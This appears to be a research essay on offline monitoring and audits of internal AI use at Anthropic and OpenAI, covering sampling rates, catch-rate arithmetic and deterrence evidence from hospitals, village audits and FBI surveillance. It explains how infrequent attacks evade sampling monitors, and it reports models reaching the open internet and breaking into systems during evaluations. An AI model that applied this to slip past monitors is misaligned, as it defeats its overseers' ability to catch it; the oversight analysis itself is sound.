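The formula assumes independence, meaning that whether the monitor catches one session has no bearing on whether it catches the next. This assumption often fails because people repeat themselves. An engineer who describes every search for a flaw as routine testing will probably fool the same monitor every time. Suppose the 80% means that the monitor always recognises four misusers in five and never recognises the fifth. Then, even if it screens every session, its chance of catching a randomly chosen misuser stays at 80% however many sessions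 there are, whereas the formula would put it at almost 100%. Independence also fails when the software leaves all of a person's sessions out of the sample, which reduces the chance of catching that person to zero.

Dependence can also help the company. Once a reviewer has confirmed one case of misuse, the company can read everything else the person responsible did, including the sessions the monitor skipped.

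Anthropic's argument that a misbehaving model would be caught relies partly on the model misbehaving repeatedly. If a model with many opportunities attacked at random, even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, it would attack either never or more than once about 63% of the time. A person doesn't have to act at random, and the engineer can take one flaw, sell it and never do it again, so the column for one session is the relevant one. This kind of monitoring is much better suited to catching espionage that lasts for months.

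### How much Anthropic and OpenAI screen

In February, Anthropic ran its monitor on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. The share of actions checked was higher, because each run also covered the earlier actions in the session.

By August the company was reporting coverage separately for each type of traffic and using two monitors. One receives only what the model wrote, and the other also receives what the user asked for. These are the rates that rud.is gives from the August report:

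| Internal traffic | What the monitor receives | Share screened |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

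The second monitor reaches more than 25% of sessions, because the 25% applies to individual actions. If the software picks actions independently, the monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of examining at least one in a session with ten such actions. rud.is reports that about half of all text from agent tools reaches this monitor at some point.

Coverage improved after February, and the number of sessions that people read rose from about 20 to about 50 a week. Most of the improvement came by April, when an update gave the same sampling rates and number of reviews as the August report, which covers events up to 15 July. If staff used agents more between April and July, 50 reviews a week covered a smaller share of that use.

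The low screening rates matter because, according to rud.is, all of the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred in the traffic screened at 0.2%. These rates may be out of date, because Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had extended its offline monitoring.

OpenAI has published fewer figures. It says it monitors all standard internal coding agents, which is broader coverage than any rate in Anthropic's table except the first. It has also reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A monitor that caught every obvious case but no subtle ones would then get the same result.

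Once a company knows what to look for, it can also search all the old records it has kept. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes one such search. The search found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Routinely sampling 0.2% of transcripts would probably have missed most of the relevant ones.

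However, something has to prompt such a search. Zvi objects to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice dangerous behaviour, because the company did not notice its models breaking into real systems during evaluations until events at OpenAI led it to look. The objection is fair, although routine monitoring did not cover most evaluations at the time. For staff misuse, a colleague's complaint or a stolen flaw offered for sale might prompt the search.

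### What a transcript can show about intent

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 excludes threats that centrally involve people deliberately causing harm. The monitoring that the company describes in most detail also focuses mainly on harm done by the AI agent, with employees as possible victims.

An output-only monitor is especially limited for finding misuse by staff. If it flags an agent that copied confidential files to an outside server, a reviewer without the request can't tell whether the employee ordered the copying or the agent chose to do it. In April, Anthropic passed everything this monitor flagged to the second monitor, which also received the request. This did not help with sessions in which the agent's work looked normal and only the request would have revealed the problem.

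The full transcript can give a reviewer evidence of what an employee wanted and knew. The employee may have asked for the forbidden act in plain words, rephrased a request several times after the model declined it, told the agent to remove traces, or carried on after a warning. The transcript can also clear someone, for example by showing that an agent deleted files the employee had told it to leave alone.

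The transcript is much weaker evidence of what the person meant to do afterwards than of what they asked for, since an honest security researcher could make the same request as a thief. Besides looking at the user's stated purpose, an investigator would check whether a manager had assigned the work and where the results went. Neither fact is in the text that the monitor receives unless the company adds it.

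Anthropic has other systems meant to catch people. According to its February risk report, the security team monitors activity on the company's servers and devices for outside attackers and malicious insiders. Separate screens check for particular kinds of misuse, such as work on biological weapons, and cover much of the internal traffic but not all. These systems may be better suited to catching the engineer than the AI monitors are. The report gives no catch rates for them, though it gives several for the monitors aimed at models.

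Staff may also know more about the monitoring than models do. Anthropic says its safeguards depend to a significant extent on secrecy. Secrecy is reasonable protection against a model, which might otherwise learn the details in training, but it is less useful against employees. Technical employees could read the passages that the company redacted from the public version of its sabotage report. A catch rate measured on a model that doesn't know how the monitoring works may therefore overstate how often it would catch an employee who does.

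### Whether outsiders can judge the pipeline

GovAI concludes that nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can tell from their publications how effective their offline monitoring is. It recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks, meaning artificial transcripts of harmful behaviour, that reach human review.
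3. Report the share of those reviewed attacks that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

The share of traffic screened, the share of attacks in that traffic that reach a reviewer, and the share of those that reviewers escalate have to be read together. If a hypothetical company screens 25% of its traffic, 80% of the attacks in that traffic reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those, the company acts on 18% of attacks (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9). Publishing only the 90% would give a very different impression.

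Anthropic does well on the first recommendation, at least up to July. On the second, GovAI criticizes the company for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the attacks survive the later filters. This is mostly right, but Anthropic did run one such test. It inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's real traffic, and four passed the second filter. This is the right test, but the sample is so small that a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 99%. The company ran no such test for its output-only monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how this affects the catch rate.

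The April update gives no figures on the third and fourth recommendations. It describes how staff respond to incidents, but not how often reviewers recognise a planted attack or how long it takes someone to read a real one. An outsider could not tell whether a reviewer would see the engineer's session the next morning or a month later.

The fifth needs the most adapting for staff misuse. Anthropic's tests include attacks written by a METR employee and real transcripts altered by hand, which are more realistic than attacks invented entirely by a model, but they imitate sabotage by an AI. To measure whether a pipeline catches people, a company would have to plant sessions in which an authorised employee asks for something forbidden, gives a plausible excuse and the model complies. It should also plant innocent sessions by red-teamers and security researchers, to learn how often it would wrongly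 accuse someone. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

OpenAI meets less of the standard. Its statement about standard coding agents partly satisfies the first recommendation. The perfect agreement with its employees' flags satisfies none of the others, because employees flagged only what they happened to notice.

### Two weeks to detect, 90 minutes to contain

GovAI's fourth recommendation is about delay. Contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks in April 2026, which shows why delay matters. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, according to The Next Web. It then contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

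Time to detection runs from the start of the misuse until the company knows about it. Time to containment, as Anthropic used the term here, runs from then until the misuse stops. Ninety minutes is less than half a percent of two weeks, so even if Anthropic had contained the access instantly, it would barely have shortened Mythos Preview's exposure.

The source of the tip is not public. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company confirmed an investigation one day after Bloomberg's article about unauthorised users. This was probably the same episode, so the tip could have come from the reporters' enquiries. No published account credits a monitor with the discovery. The contractors were working in a vendor's environment, which the monitoring of employees' agents may not have covered.

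Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, cites a finding by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. Anthropic's time of 90 minutes is far shorter, but it was measured from the tip. A company that reports only its containment time can look fast even if misuse continued for months before anyone detected it, so it should also report how long detection took.

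How much the delay matters depends on the harm. If an employee has poisoned training data, a company that finds out two weeks later may still be able to discard the data and retrain. Anthropic similarly considers its monitoring of models a significant defence against threats the company can recover from. By contrast, the buyer of the engineer's browser flaw would have it within the hour. A reviewer who reads the session two weeks later can identify the seller and warn the browser's maker, but cannot get the flaw back.

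## Whether the prospect of an audit changes behaviour

A review two weeks after a session cannot stop what happened in it, but it may prevent misuse if staff expect it and decide beforehand that the risk is too high. Researchers have measured this effect, which economists call deterrence, among hospital staff, waiters, village officials, mayors and taxpayers. No AI developer appears to have published data on whether reviewing its logs changes what its staff do, so any claim about deterrence at these companies rests on comparison with other settings, some of which are a poor match.

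### When misuse pays

The usual model of deterrence goes back to work on crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. A person weighs the benefit of the misuse, *b*, against the cost they expect. That cost depends on *p*, the chance of detection as the person believes it to be, on *q*, the chance that detection leads to a sanction, and on *S*, what the sanction would cost them. Misuse pays when:

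*b* > *p* × *q* × *S*

Suppose an employee wants to use an internal model for a private business. It would take 20 sessions and earn the equivalent of one month's salary, so *b* = 1. The company sanctions half of the people it detects (*q* = 0.5), and losing the job would cost the employee 20 months' salary (*S* = 20). If the company screens 5% of sessions with a monitor that catches 80% of the misuse it screens, the formula for repeated misuse gives a 56% chance of detection. The expected cost is 5.6 months' salary (0.56 × 0.5 × 20), far more than the business would earn. If the company screens only 0.2% of sessions, the chance of detection is 3% and the expected cost is 0.3 months' salary, less than the business would earn.

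The employee breaks even at a 10% chance of detection. Screening about 0.7% of sessions would achieve that if people read every flag. Someone who could gain the same month's salary in a single session would be much harder to deter. Even with 5% of sessions screened, that person would face a 4% chance of detection and an expected cost of 0.4 months' salary.

Doubling *p*, *q* or *S* has the same effect in the formula, but companies have less room to increase *S* because they can do no more than dismiss people, sue them and call the police. At a 3% chance of detection, the sanction in the example would have to cost more than 67 months' salary to deter the employee. A harsh penalty can also lower *q*, because managers hesitate to impose it. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) found this in American restaurants, where most managers were reluctant to fire waiters who stole because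 training new ones was expensive and too many were stealing to replace them all.

The *p* in the formula is a belief, so a company that screens every session but tells nobody will deter only those who guess that it does. A weak monitor that everyone fears may deter people well until somebody tests it. A fast response also matters, because people tend to care less about a penalty that is months away and because a delay leaves time to repeat the offence.

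The model assumes that people make this kind of calculation. An employee who is upset one evening and asks an internal AI tool about a former partner may not be calculating anything, and a reminder that somebody reads the logs might be a better deterrent than a stiffer penalty.

### Warnings after a first offence

The closest match to casual misuse of an internal model is a hospital employee opening a patient's medical record without a work reason. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large academic medical centre whom a monitoring system had flagged for this in the first seven months of 2018. The hospital picked 219 of them at random and emailed them on the night of the access. It told them it had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that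 this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

By the end of July, 4 (2%) of the employees who received the email had done it again, compared with 90 (40%) of those who were not sent it.

According to Jiang and colleagues, the email mentioned no penalty, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over. In the model, the email mainly raised *p*, because the recipients now knew that somebody was watching. It may also have reminded them of the rule. The trial cannot separate these two effects, but a company that only wanted to stop the snooping would not need to know which one was responsible.

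The employees who received no warning committed 326 further violations, 88 of them within 10 days of the first. A warning that took 10 days to arrive would have come too late to prevent those 88. The trial did not compare fast emails with slow ones, so it can't show whether people take a late warning less seriously.

There are some reasons for caution about the trial, which took place in one hospital. The paper calls it nonrandomized but describes a random selection. Its account of the statistics includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different paper. Culbertson is the chief executive of the monitoring company Protenus. The gap between 2% and 40% is far too wide to be chance, but a second trial, run by independent researchers at another hospital, would make its size easier to believe.

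The trial also included only employees whom the hospital had already caught. It shows that a warning stops most of them from repeating the offence, but not that the prospect of review prevents a first offence. In 313 of the 326 further violations, the employee went back to the same patient's record. Most of these employees were persistently curious about one person, and they may be easier to discourage than somebody searching for anything of value.

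Monitoring also reduced theft of money by the waiters whom Pierce and colleagues studied, though by less. Five chains with 392 restaurants installed software that searches sales records for signs of theft. In one common trick, a waiter takes a customer's cash for a drink, moves the drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing, and keeps the difference. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters responsible. Its vendor also ran it on older records, so the researchers could compare theft before and after installation.

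Flagged theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by about 7%, or $2,975 a week, although the software flagged only about $108 a week at the average restaurant. Waiters may have worked harder for tips to replace the lost income. The software flags only blatant cases, so waiters may also have stopped a good deal of theft that it missed.

Managers achieved this with few dismissals. Most of them seem to have told the waiters about the software, openly or by letting the news slip. The 2015 version of *Cleaning House* attributes the gains mainly to changes in behaviour rather than to the departure of thieves. An AI developer may be just as reluctant to dismiss a researcher who is hard to replace, but monitoring can work even when *q* × *S* is small.

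The restaurant evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because the installation dates followed the schedule of the vendor's team and the vendor supplied the data. Waiters who worked out what the software looked for could have switched to other tricks, although the rise in revenue suggests that this didn't cancel the gain. Pierce and colleagues also cite a call-centre experiment by Nagin and colleagues, in which a higher risk of audit reduced false reports of donations, but only among some workers.

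### Audits announced in advance

A company most wants to know whether people behave better when they expect an audit. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction began, villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them. The others faced the usual chance of about 4%.

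Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent.

The share of road spending that was missing was 27.7% without the announcement and 19.2% with it, a reduction of about 30%. This difference is only borderline significant, and one of Olken's statistical adjustments shrinks it from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8. When he included the culverts, walls and other small structures built with the roads, the difference was about nine points whichever method he used.

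The auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, to prove that the threat was real. They visited the rest only after the roads were complete and the engineers had measured them. Olken found no significant difference between the villages visited early and the rest. Officials in most of these villages were therefore responding to an audit that had not yet happened.

Even so, almost a fifth of the money went missing in villages that knew an audit was certain. The auditors were reasonably good at their job, and the villages they rated better on administration had less money missing. They reported a problem in 90% of villages, usually a skipped procedure or a missing receipt, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main sanction was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. Village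 heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimates that the missing share in their villages fell to about 6%.

An AI developer could be in the same position. It might log and review every session by its security researchers and still be unable to prove that one of them was looking for a flaw to sell. The researchers would then be certain to be audited but unlikely to be punished.

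Olken also found signs that favours to relatives replaced some of the theft, though he considers the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on it, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Staff who know that their company monitors its coding agents could similarly move to a tool that it doesn't monitor.

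The prospect of an audit may also make colleagues less watchful. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. On average, this did little to reduce the amount that went missing. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that such participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. They argue that effective monitoring from above can discourage people from keeping watch themselves. If so, a developer that announces an audit should also tell staff that it still needs their reports.

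### What people learn from other people's audits

Most employees of a large company will rarely face an auditor's questions, so their idea of the risk comes largely from what happens to others. Brazil's audits of municipalities help to show how such beliefs form. From 2003 the federal audit office chose municipalities by public lottery and sent teams to check how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that the office had audited before with those it was auditing for the first time. A past audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.

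The 8% measures a narrower effect than Olken's 30%. Both groups of municipalities were subject to the same lottery, so comparing them leaves out any deterrent effect the lottery had on both. If mayors had known the exact odds, a past audit should have made little difference to their estimate of the risk. But they did not know the odds, because the number of lotteries varied a good deal from year to year. Avis and colleagues think mayors judged the risk partly by their own experience and partly by their neighbours'.

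The data on neighbouring municipalities support this. For each additional neighbour the office had audited, corruption fell by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television. The researchers found no such effect in municipalities without local media.

Staff need to know that monitoring exists and that it has led to sanctions, preferably from real cases with the names removed, but they don't need to know the sampling rates. When Avis and colleagues simulated a policy of informing every municipality about audits nearby, it had only a modest effect, because mayors raise their estimate of the risk when they hear that a neighbour was audited and lower it when they hear that none was. A company that told its staff it screened 0.2% of some traffic would probably encourage as many people as it deterred.

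The same simulations allow a rough comparison between the likelihood of an audit and the severity of punishment. Raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% reduced corruption by 9.8%. Raising the chance of an audit by 10% reduced it by 14.6% among mayors in their first term, and by 9.3% among those in their second, who could not run again. The higher chance of an audit was therefore clearly more effective only among mayors who could seek re-election. These figures come from a model fitted to the data, not from an experiment.

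Real experiments have also changed the risk of an audit. Avis and colleagues describe one by Zamboni and Litschig, in which the Brazilian office told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. The announcement raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, to one in four, and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

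Past audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed forms or poor storage of food and medical equipment. This makes sense if the audits worked through fear, since people do not choose to make mistakes. For the same reason, if the deletion of computing jobs on Anthropic's cluster was an accident, the threat of an audit would probably have done little to prevent it.

In Brazil, Avis and colleagues counted the corrupt acts that auditors found, so a mayor who had learned to hide them better would look more honest. They tested for this and found no evidence of it. The results may also apply less well to AI developers' staff, because mayors risk prosecution and a ban from public office, whereas many kinds of staff misuse would break only a company rule.

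### How long the effect lasts

The hospital trial ran for seven months, and Pierce and colleagues estimated the effect on restaurants over three months. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) observe, in discussing tax audits, that the basic deterrence model is of little help with longer periods. Tax records are more useful because they cover the same people for years.

In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied a British programme of more than 53,000 random audits. People selected for audit reported higher tax bills for five years afterwards, though the effect shrank over time. In the 2019 version of the paper, they estimated the additional tax over those years at 1.5 times what the audits recovered directly.

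Only people the auditors had found in error changed their reporting, and they did so whether or not they had paid a penalty. Advani and colleagues saw no sign that people cheat more just after an audit, even among those the audit had cleared. Some laboratory experiments had suggested that people do this because they think a second audit is unlikely to follow soon.

The proposed explanation is that the tax office learns from an audit what somebody really earns, which makes a false figure easier to spot the next year. Fear has little to do with it. The effect lasted longest for stable kinds of income, where old information stays useful. An AI developer that investigates an employee also learns what that person's normal work looks like, but this knowledge would go out of date when the employee changed projects, so the benefit might not last as long as it does for the tax office.

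Evidence from Norway points more to taxpayers themselves learning from audits. Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, studied random audits of a single item on the tax return, "other deductions". People who had claimed too much reduced their claims by 12% the next year and by 5% in the fifth year, although fewer than 1% of those audited received a penalty. Hebous and colleagues argue that at least some of them had misunderstood the rules and learned from being corrected. This is a reason for a developer to tell staff about small breaches even when it doesn't intend to punish anyone.

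Predictable audits may lose their effect sooner than random ones. Avis and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced municipal corruption for a while, but the improvement had faded by later rounds of audits. In Brazil, audits were random, so mayors could not predict them. If a developer always reviews helpful-only access in June, staff can expect no review during the rest of the year.

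### Which kinds of misuse the experiments resemble

The hospital result applies best to misuse out of curiosity or convenience. The contractor who helped an online forum use Mythos Preview, apparently for tasks such as making websites, had little to gain and some reason to fear losing the work. A message sent promptly might well have stopped the misuse. The comparison is weaker where the rule is vague. Hospital staff should know they may not read a neighbour's record, but an AI company's staff may honestly disagree about whether planning a holiday with an internal model counts as misuse. Some contractors also have less to lose than employees, because they can find similar work elsewhere within days.

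The restaurant and Indonesian road studies are more relevant to misuse for private gain, and they suggest a reduction of perhaps a fifth to a third. Both involved people who could steal a little at a time, much like an employee who runs a side business on an internal model. The engineer who sells one browser flaw is different because the whole gain comes from one sale. If the flaw sold for a year's salary and the chance of detection were only 4%, the expected cost of 0.4 months' salary would hardly affect the engineer's decision.

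None of the experiments involved espionage or sabotage. A foreign government may pay a spy, which raises *b*, and the spy may have a safe country to flee to, which lowers *S*. Training also helps a spy find unmonitored parts of a system. Review might still be useful if it forced the spy to work slowly and copy less, but none of these studies measured this.

Mayors are the nearest equivalent to executives who order misuse, since they run the organisation under audit. But mayors could not dismiss the auditors, who worked for the federal government, published their reports and sent them to prosecutors and the police. An executive who controls the auditors' jobs can push *q* close to zero, and then better detection or a harsher rule has little effect.

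### How a developer could measure deterrence

A developer with a working monitor could repeat the hospital trial on its own staff. It would take people the monitor had flagged for minor breaches, notify a random half of them the same night, and count how many in each half repeated the breach.

The number of people a trial would need depends on the size of the effect. If a notice cut the share of repeat offenders from 40% to 2%, as in the hospital, 20 people in each group would usually be enough to show it. If the reduction were only 8%, the effect of a past audit in Brazil, the share would fall from 40% to about 37%, and the company would need roughly 3,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few developers will have so many offenders, so a small trial that found no effect would not rule out a reduction of that size.

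The hospital let known violations continue for months so that it could compare the groups. That might be acceptable for staff who forget to state the purpose of a session, but it would be reckless for somebody who is using a helpful-only model to ask about pathogens. A safer design would notify everyone and, for breaches that can wait a week, randomly vary the delay between the same night and a week later. It would also test whether faster notification works better, which the hospital trial left open.

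To learn whether the prospect of review prevents first offences, the company would have to vary what it told people beforehand. It could announce a coming audit to some teams and not to others, as Olken did with villages, then review how both groups used the tools. The two groups would need to have little contact with each other. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because officials in neighbouring villages would otherwise have heard about the audits and worried about being audited themselves.

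### Harm that an audit cannot undo

One objection to auditing is that review after the fact is useless against catastrophic misuse, so companies should spend the money on preventive controls. If somebody uses a helpful-only model to design a pathogen and then releases it, an auditor who reads the transcript a month later can help explain the epidemic but can't prevent it.

This is right about the final act, but a review can still deter earlier acts, even if it comes after them, provided that the person expects it and cares about its result. In most of the villages Olken studied, the auditors arrived after the road was complete, when the money had been spent or stolen. Officials still took less because they expected the visit.

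Many catastrophic acts also require preparation, which an audit can find in time. Anthropic thinks that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. Suppose somebody needs 20 sessions, one every working day for four weeks, and a monitor has a 20% chance of flagging each. If reviewers read the flags the next day, the chance of catching the person before the last session ends is about 99%. If they take two weeks, they can read only the flags from the first ten sessions in time, and the chance falls to 89%. If they take four weeks, it is zero. Coverage still matters more than speed when few sessions are screened. With 0.2% screening and a two-week delay, the chance is under 2%.

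These figures apply only if each session gives the monitor an independent chance to detect misuse and reviewers recognise misuse when they see it. A careful person who makes every session look like vaccine research would be much less likely to be caught.

Once the company has caught somebody, it can take away their access. This works even on people whom no penalty would deter. Moving someone to the public model is a mild step, so the company can do it even when the evidence is too weak for dismissal. At the hospital, two in five of those who heard nothing offended again, which gives some support to acting early. The hospital's figures do not show that people who commit small breaches go on to commit large ones. Most people who would use a restricted model to build a website presumably have no interest in weapons, so removing their access would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

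Deterrence also has a limit that better monitoring cannot overcome. Since *p* and *q* are probabilities, the expected cost can never exceed *S*. Someone who values the act more than everything a company or court could take away will go ahead even if detection and punishment are certain. That may be true of a person who expects to die in the attack or an agent who will be abroad before anyone reads the log.

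Auditors can't detect the preparation when hardly any of it happens on the company's systems. An employee with the right permissions might copy a model's weights in one session, or plan for months on a personal computer and use the company's systems only on the last day. The prospect of a review the following week would not stop such a person.

Even where deterrence works, the reductions in these studies would not be enough to prevent the most serious misuse. A 22% reduction in theft is useful to a restaurant chain, but if a developer's review reduced attempts at mass murder by the same proportion, 78% of them would still go ahead. For the few uses that could cause irreversible harm, the company needs controls that act beforehand, such as a second person's approval or a filter that blocks the answer. Audits then have the more modest job of checking that those controls are running. On Anthropic's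 contractor platforms, for example, the biological filters were not running.

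## What oversight reports changed in surveillance programmes that continued

Audits can also lead an organisation to adopt preventive controls. American intelligence agencies have about twenty years of public experience with this. Their staff use powerful tools to search private communications, and lawyers and inspectors review the searches afterwards. These reviews have led to new rules, software and training while the programmes mostly continued, so it is sometimes possible to see whether misuse fell.

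### How the FBI came to change its search tools

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection inevitably includes messages from Americans in touch with them. FBI staff can search the Bureau's share of it for an American's name, phone number or email address. A search is proper only if its purpose is to find foreign intelligence, its terms are no broader than necessary, and specific facts suggest that it will find some. Agents break this rule if they look up a neighbour or run a long list of names in case something turns up.

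The main official account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI staff searched this data in the year to April 2025, a group small enough to compare with an AI developer's staff.

From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who check the FBI's searches noticed that improper searches were increasing. Many came from batch jobs, which run a list of names under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which must approve the search rules every year, found that the FBI's practice was inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

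The FBI first responded in 2019 with new guidance and training. It also required staff to give a reason, which they could pick from a drop-down list, before reading results about an American. Over the next two years the lawyers still found serious violations, including searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, for members of Congress and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and questioned whether the drop-down list produced a real statement of facts.

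By then the FBI had begun to change the software and the approvals as well.

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| June and August 2021 | The systems stop searching Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include it |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve batch jobs of 100 or more searches |
| Autumn 2021 | Staff must explain each search for an American in their own words |
| November 2021 and 2022 | The department issues detailed guidance, and yearly online training becomes compulsory |
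| March 2022 | Senior officials must approve searches about politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects |

The first change came in 2021, when the FBI's systems stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default. Before then, an agent who only wanted to check the FBI's other databases could search Americans' messages without knowing it. The FBI had chosen the default so that nobody would miss a threat.

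In 2023 the FBI added a scale of penalties for negligent searches and extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to every batch of searches. Congress wrote many of these measures into law in April 2024. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit each search within 180 days.

### Fewer searches, and fewer improper ones

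The next table shows the yearly number of searches for Americans and the share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard. The counts to 2024 and the failure rates come from the Inspector General. The last count comes from an FBI letter reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Failed the legal standard |
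|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | no comparable figure |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | no comparable figure |
| 2024 | 5,518 | under 1% (year to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | no comparable figure |

Searches fell by 96% between 2021 and 2022. The 2021 count was unusually high because one investigation into foreign hackers used very large batch jobs, but the 2022 count was also 86% below 2020's. The new default is the most likely cause. The surveillance court compared three months after the change with three months earlier in the year and saw no other apparent explanation for the drop. However, the approval rule for large batch jobs also started that June and probably accounts for some of the drop.

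The fall in searches looks bigger in some accounts because the FBI changed how it counts them. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the FBI first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. It then switched to a figure closer to the number of Americans it had searched for, which is lower because agents often search for the same person repeatedly. Comparing 3.4 million with the 2023 figure of 57,094 therefore mixes two measures. The table seems to use the newer measure throughout, since its figures for 2021 and 2022 are lower than those first reported.

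The share of searches that were improper fell too, but only about 13-fold, compared with 537-fold for the number of searches. If the 9.4% rate applied to all searches in 2021, about 279,000 were improper. Applying the 0.75% rate from the year to April 2025 to searches in 2024 gives about 41. The 2021 estimate is very rough because the lawyers had reviewed only samples, but it suggests that the FBI reduced improper searches mainly by eliminating searches, many of which nobody had meant to run.

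The remaining searches complied much better with the rules. The lawyers audited 9,089 searches, including repeats, in the year to April 2025. Of these, 127 broke some rule and 68 failed the legal standard. Typing errors caused 37 of the 68 failures. In another 13, the user left out a limit, such as one restricting the search to a single type of case. The user lacked the facts to justify the search in only 18, or about one in 500 of the searches audited.

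The FBI's own auditors found that 82% of the searches they sampled from the year to March 2021 met the standard, compared with 96% from July 2021 to March 2022. Their samples also included other surveillance data, but most of this improvement came before the penalties of 2023 and the law of 2024, so neither can have caused it. The FBI introduced the new settings, approvals, written reasons and guidance within a few months of each other, and the Inspector General did not try to measure their effects separately. The failure rate may also have fallen because occasional users, who are more likely to make mistakes, stopped searching.

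Several officials told the Inspector General that the number of searches had fallen too far, and that the FBI could miss a threat because staff were avoiding searches they ought to run. They blamed the paperwork, "audit fatigue" from answering two sets of reviewers, and fear of what some employees called "FISA jail". Penalties were rare, and staff seem to have feared them far more than the odds justified. Of more than 800 matters that the FBI had decided by November 2024, it found negligence in six. The evidence that staff avoided searches is mostly hearsay. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody had analysed why the number fell.

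The total number of searches rose by about a third in 2025. Searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious organisations, rose faster, from 227 to 839, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report that the board did not vote on. The increase could reflect new threats, better labelling or a greater willingness to look into such people, and it is impossible to tell which from the count. The Inspector General found no sensitive search that failed the legal standard in the year to April 2025, but that period covers only part of the increase.

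### Searches that nobody counted

These figures leave out an unknown number of searches. In August 2024 the department's lawyers learned that a filter in the FBI's main system let staff choose from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. Choosing an American from the list amounted to a search for that person, but the software did not record it as one, so it did not prompt staff for an approval or a reason, and auditors never saw the search. The lawyers cannot use the system and have found features like this by watching FBI staff at work. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper recording.

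The lawyers think most of these searches would have met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed a search that somebody had already run. Just Security rightly objects that nobody can know this without records, so the true number of searches and the compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. Staff may also have used the filter more as ordinary searches became harder to run. If so, part of the measured fall was only a move to a tool whose use nobody counted, but there are no records to test this either.

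The problem may have been more widespread. A critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, cites press reports of an undisclosed court ruling about similar filters at the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

Some searches also escape the full audit because they are labelled wrongly. The lawyers audit every search that FBI staff label as concerning an American, but only samples of the rest. In one set of 10,667 searches labelled as concerning foreigners, 64 concerned Americans. This rate is low, and it can be measured only because someone checked searches outside the fully audited group.

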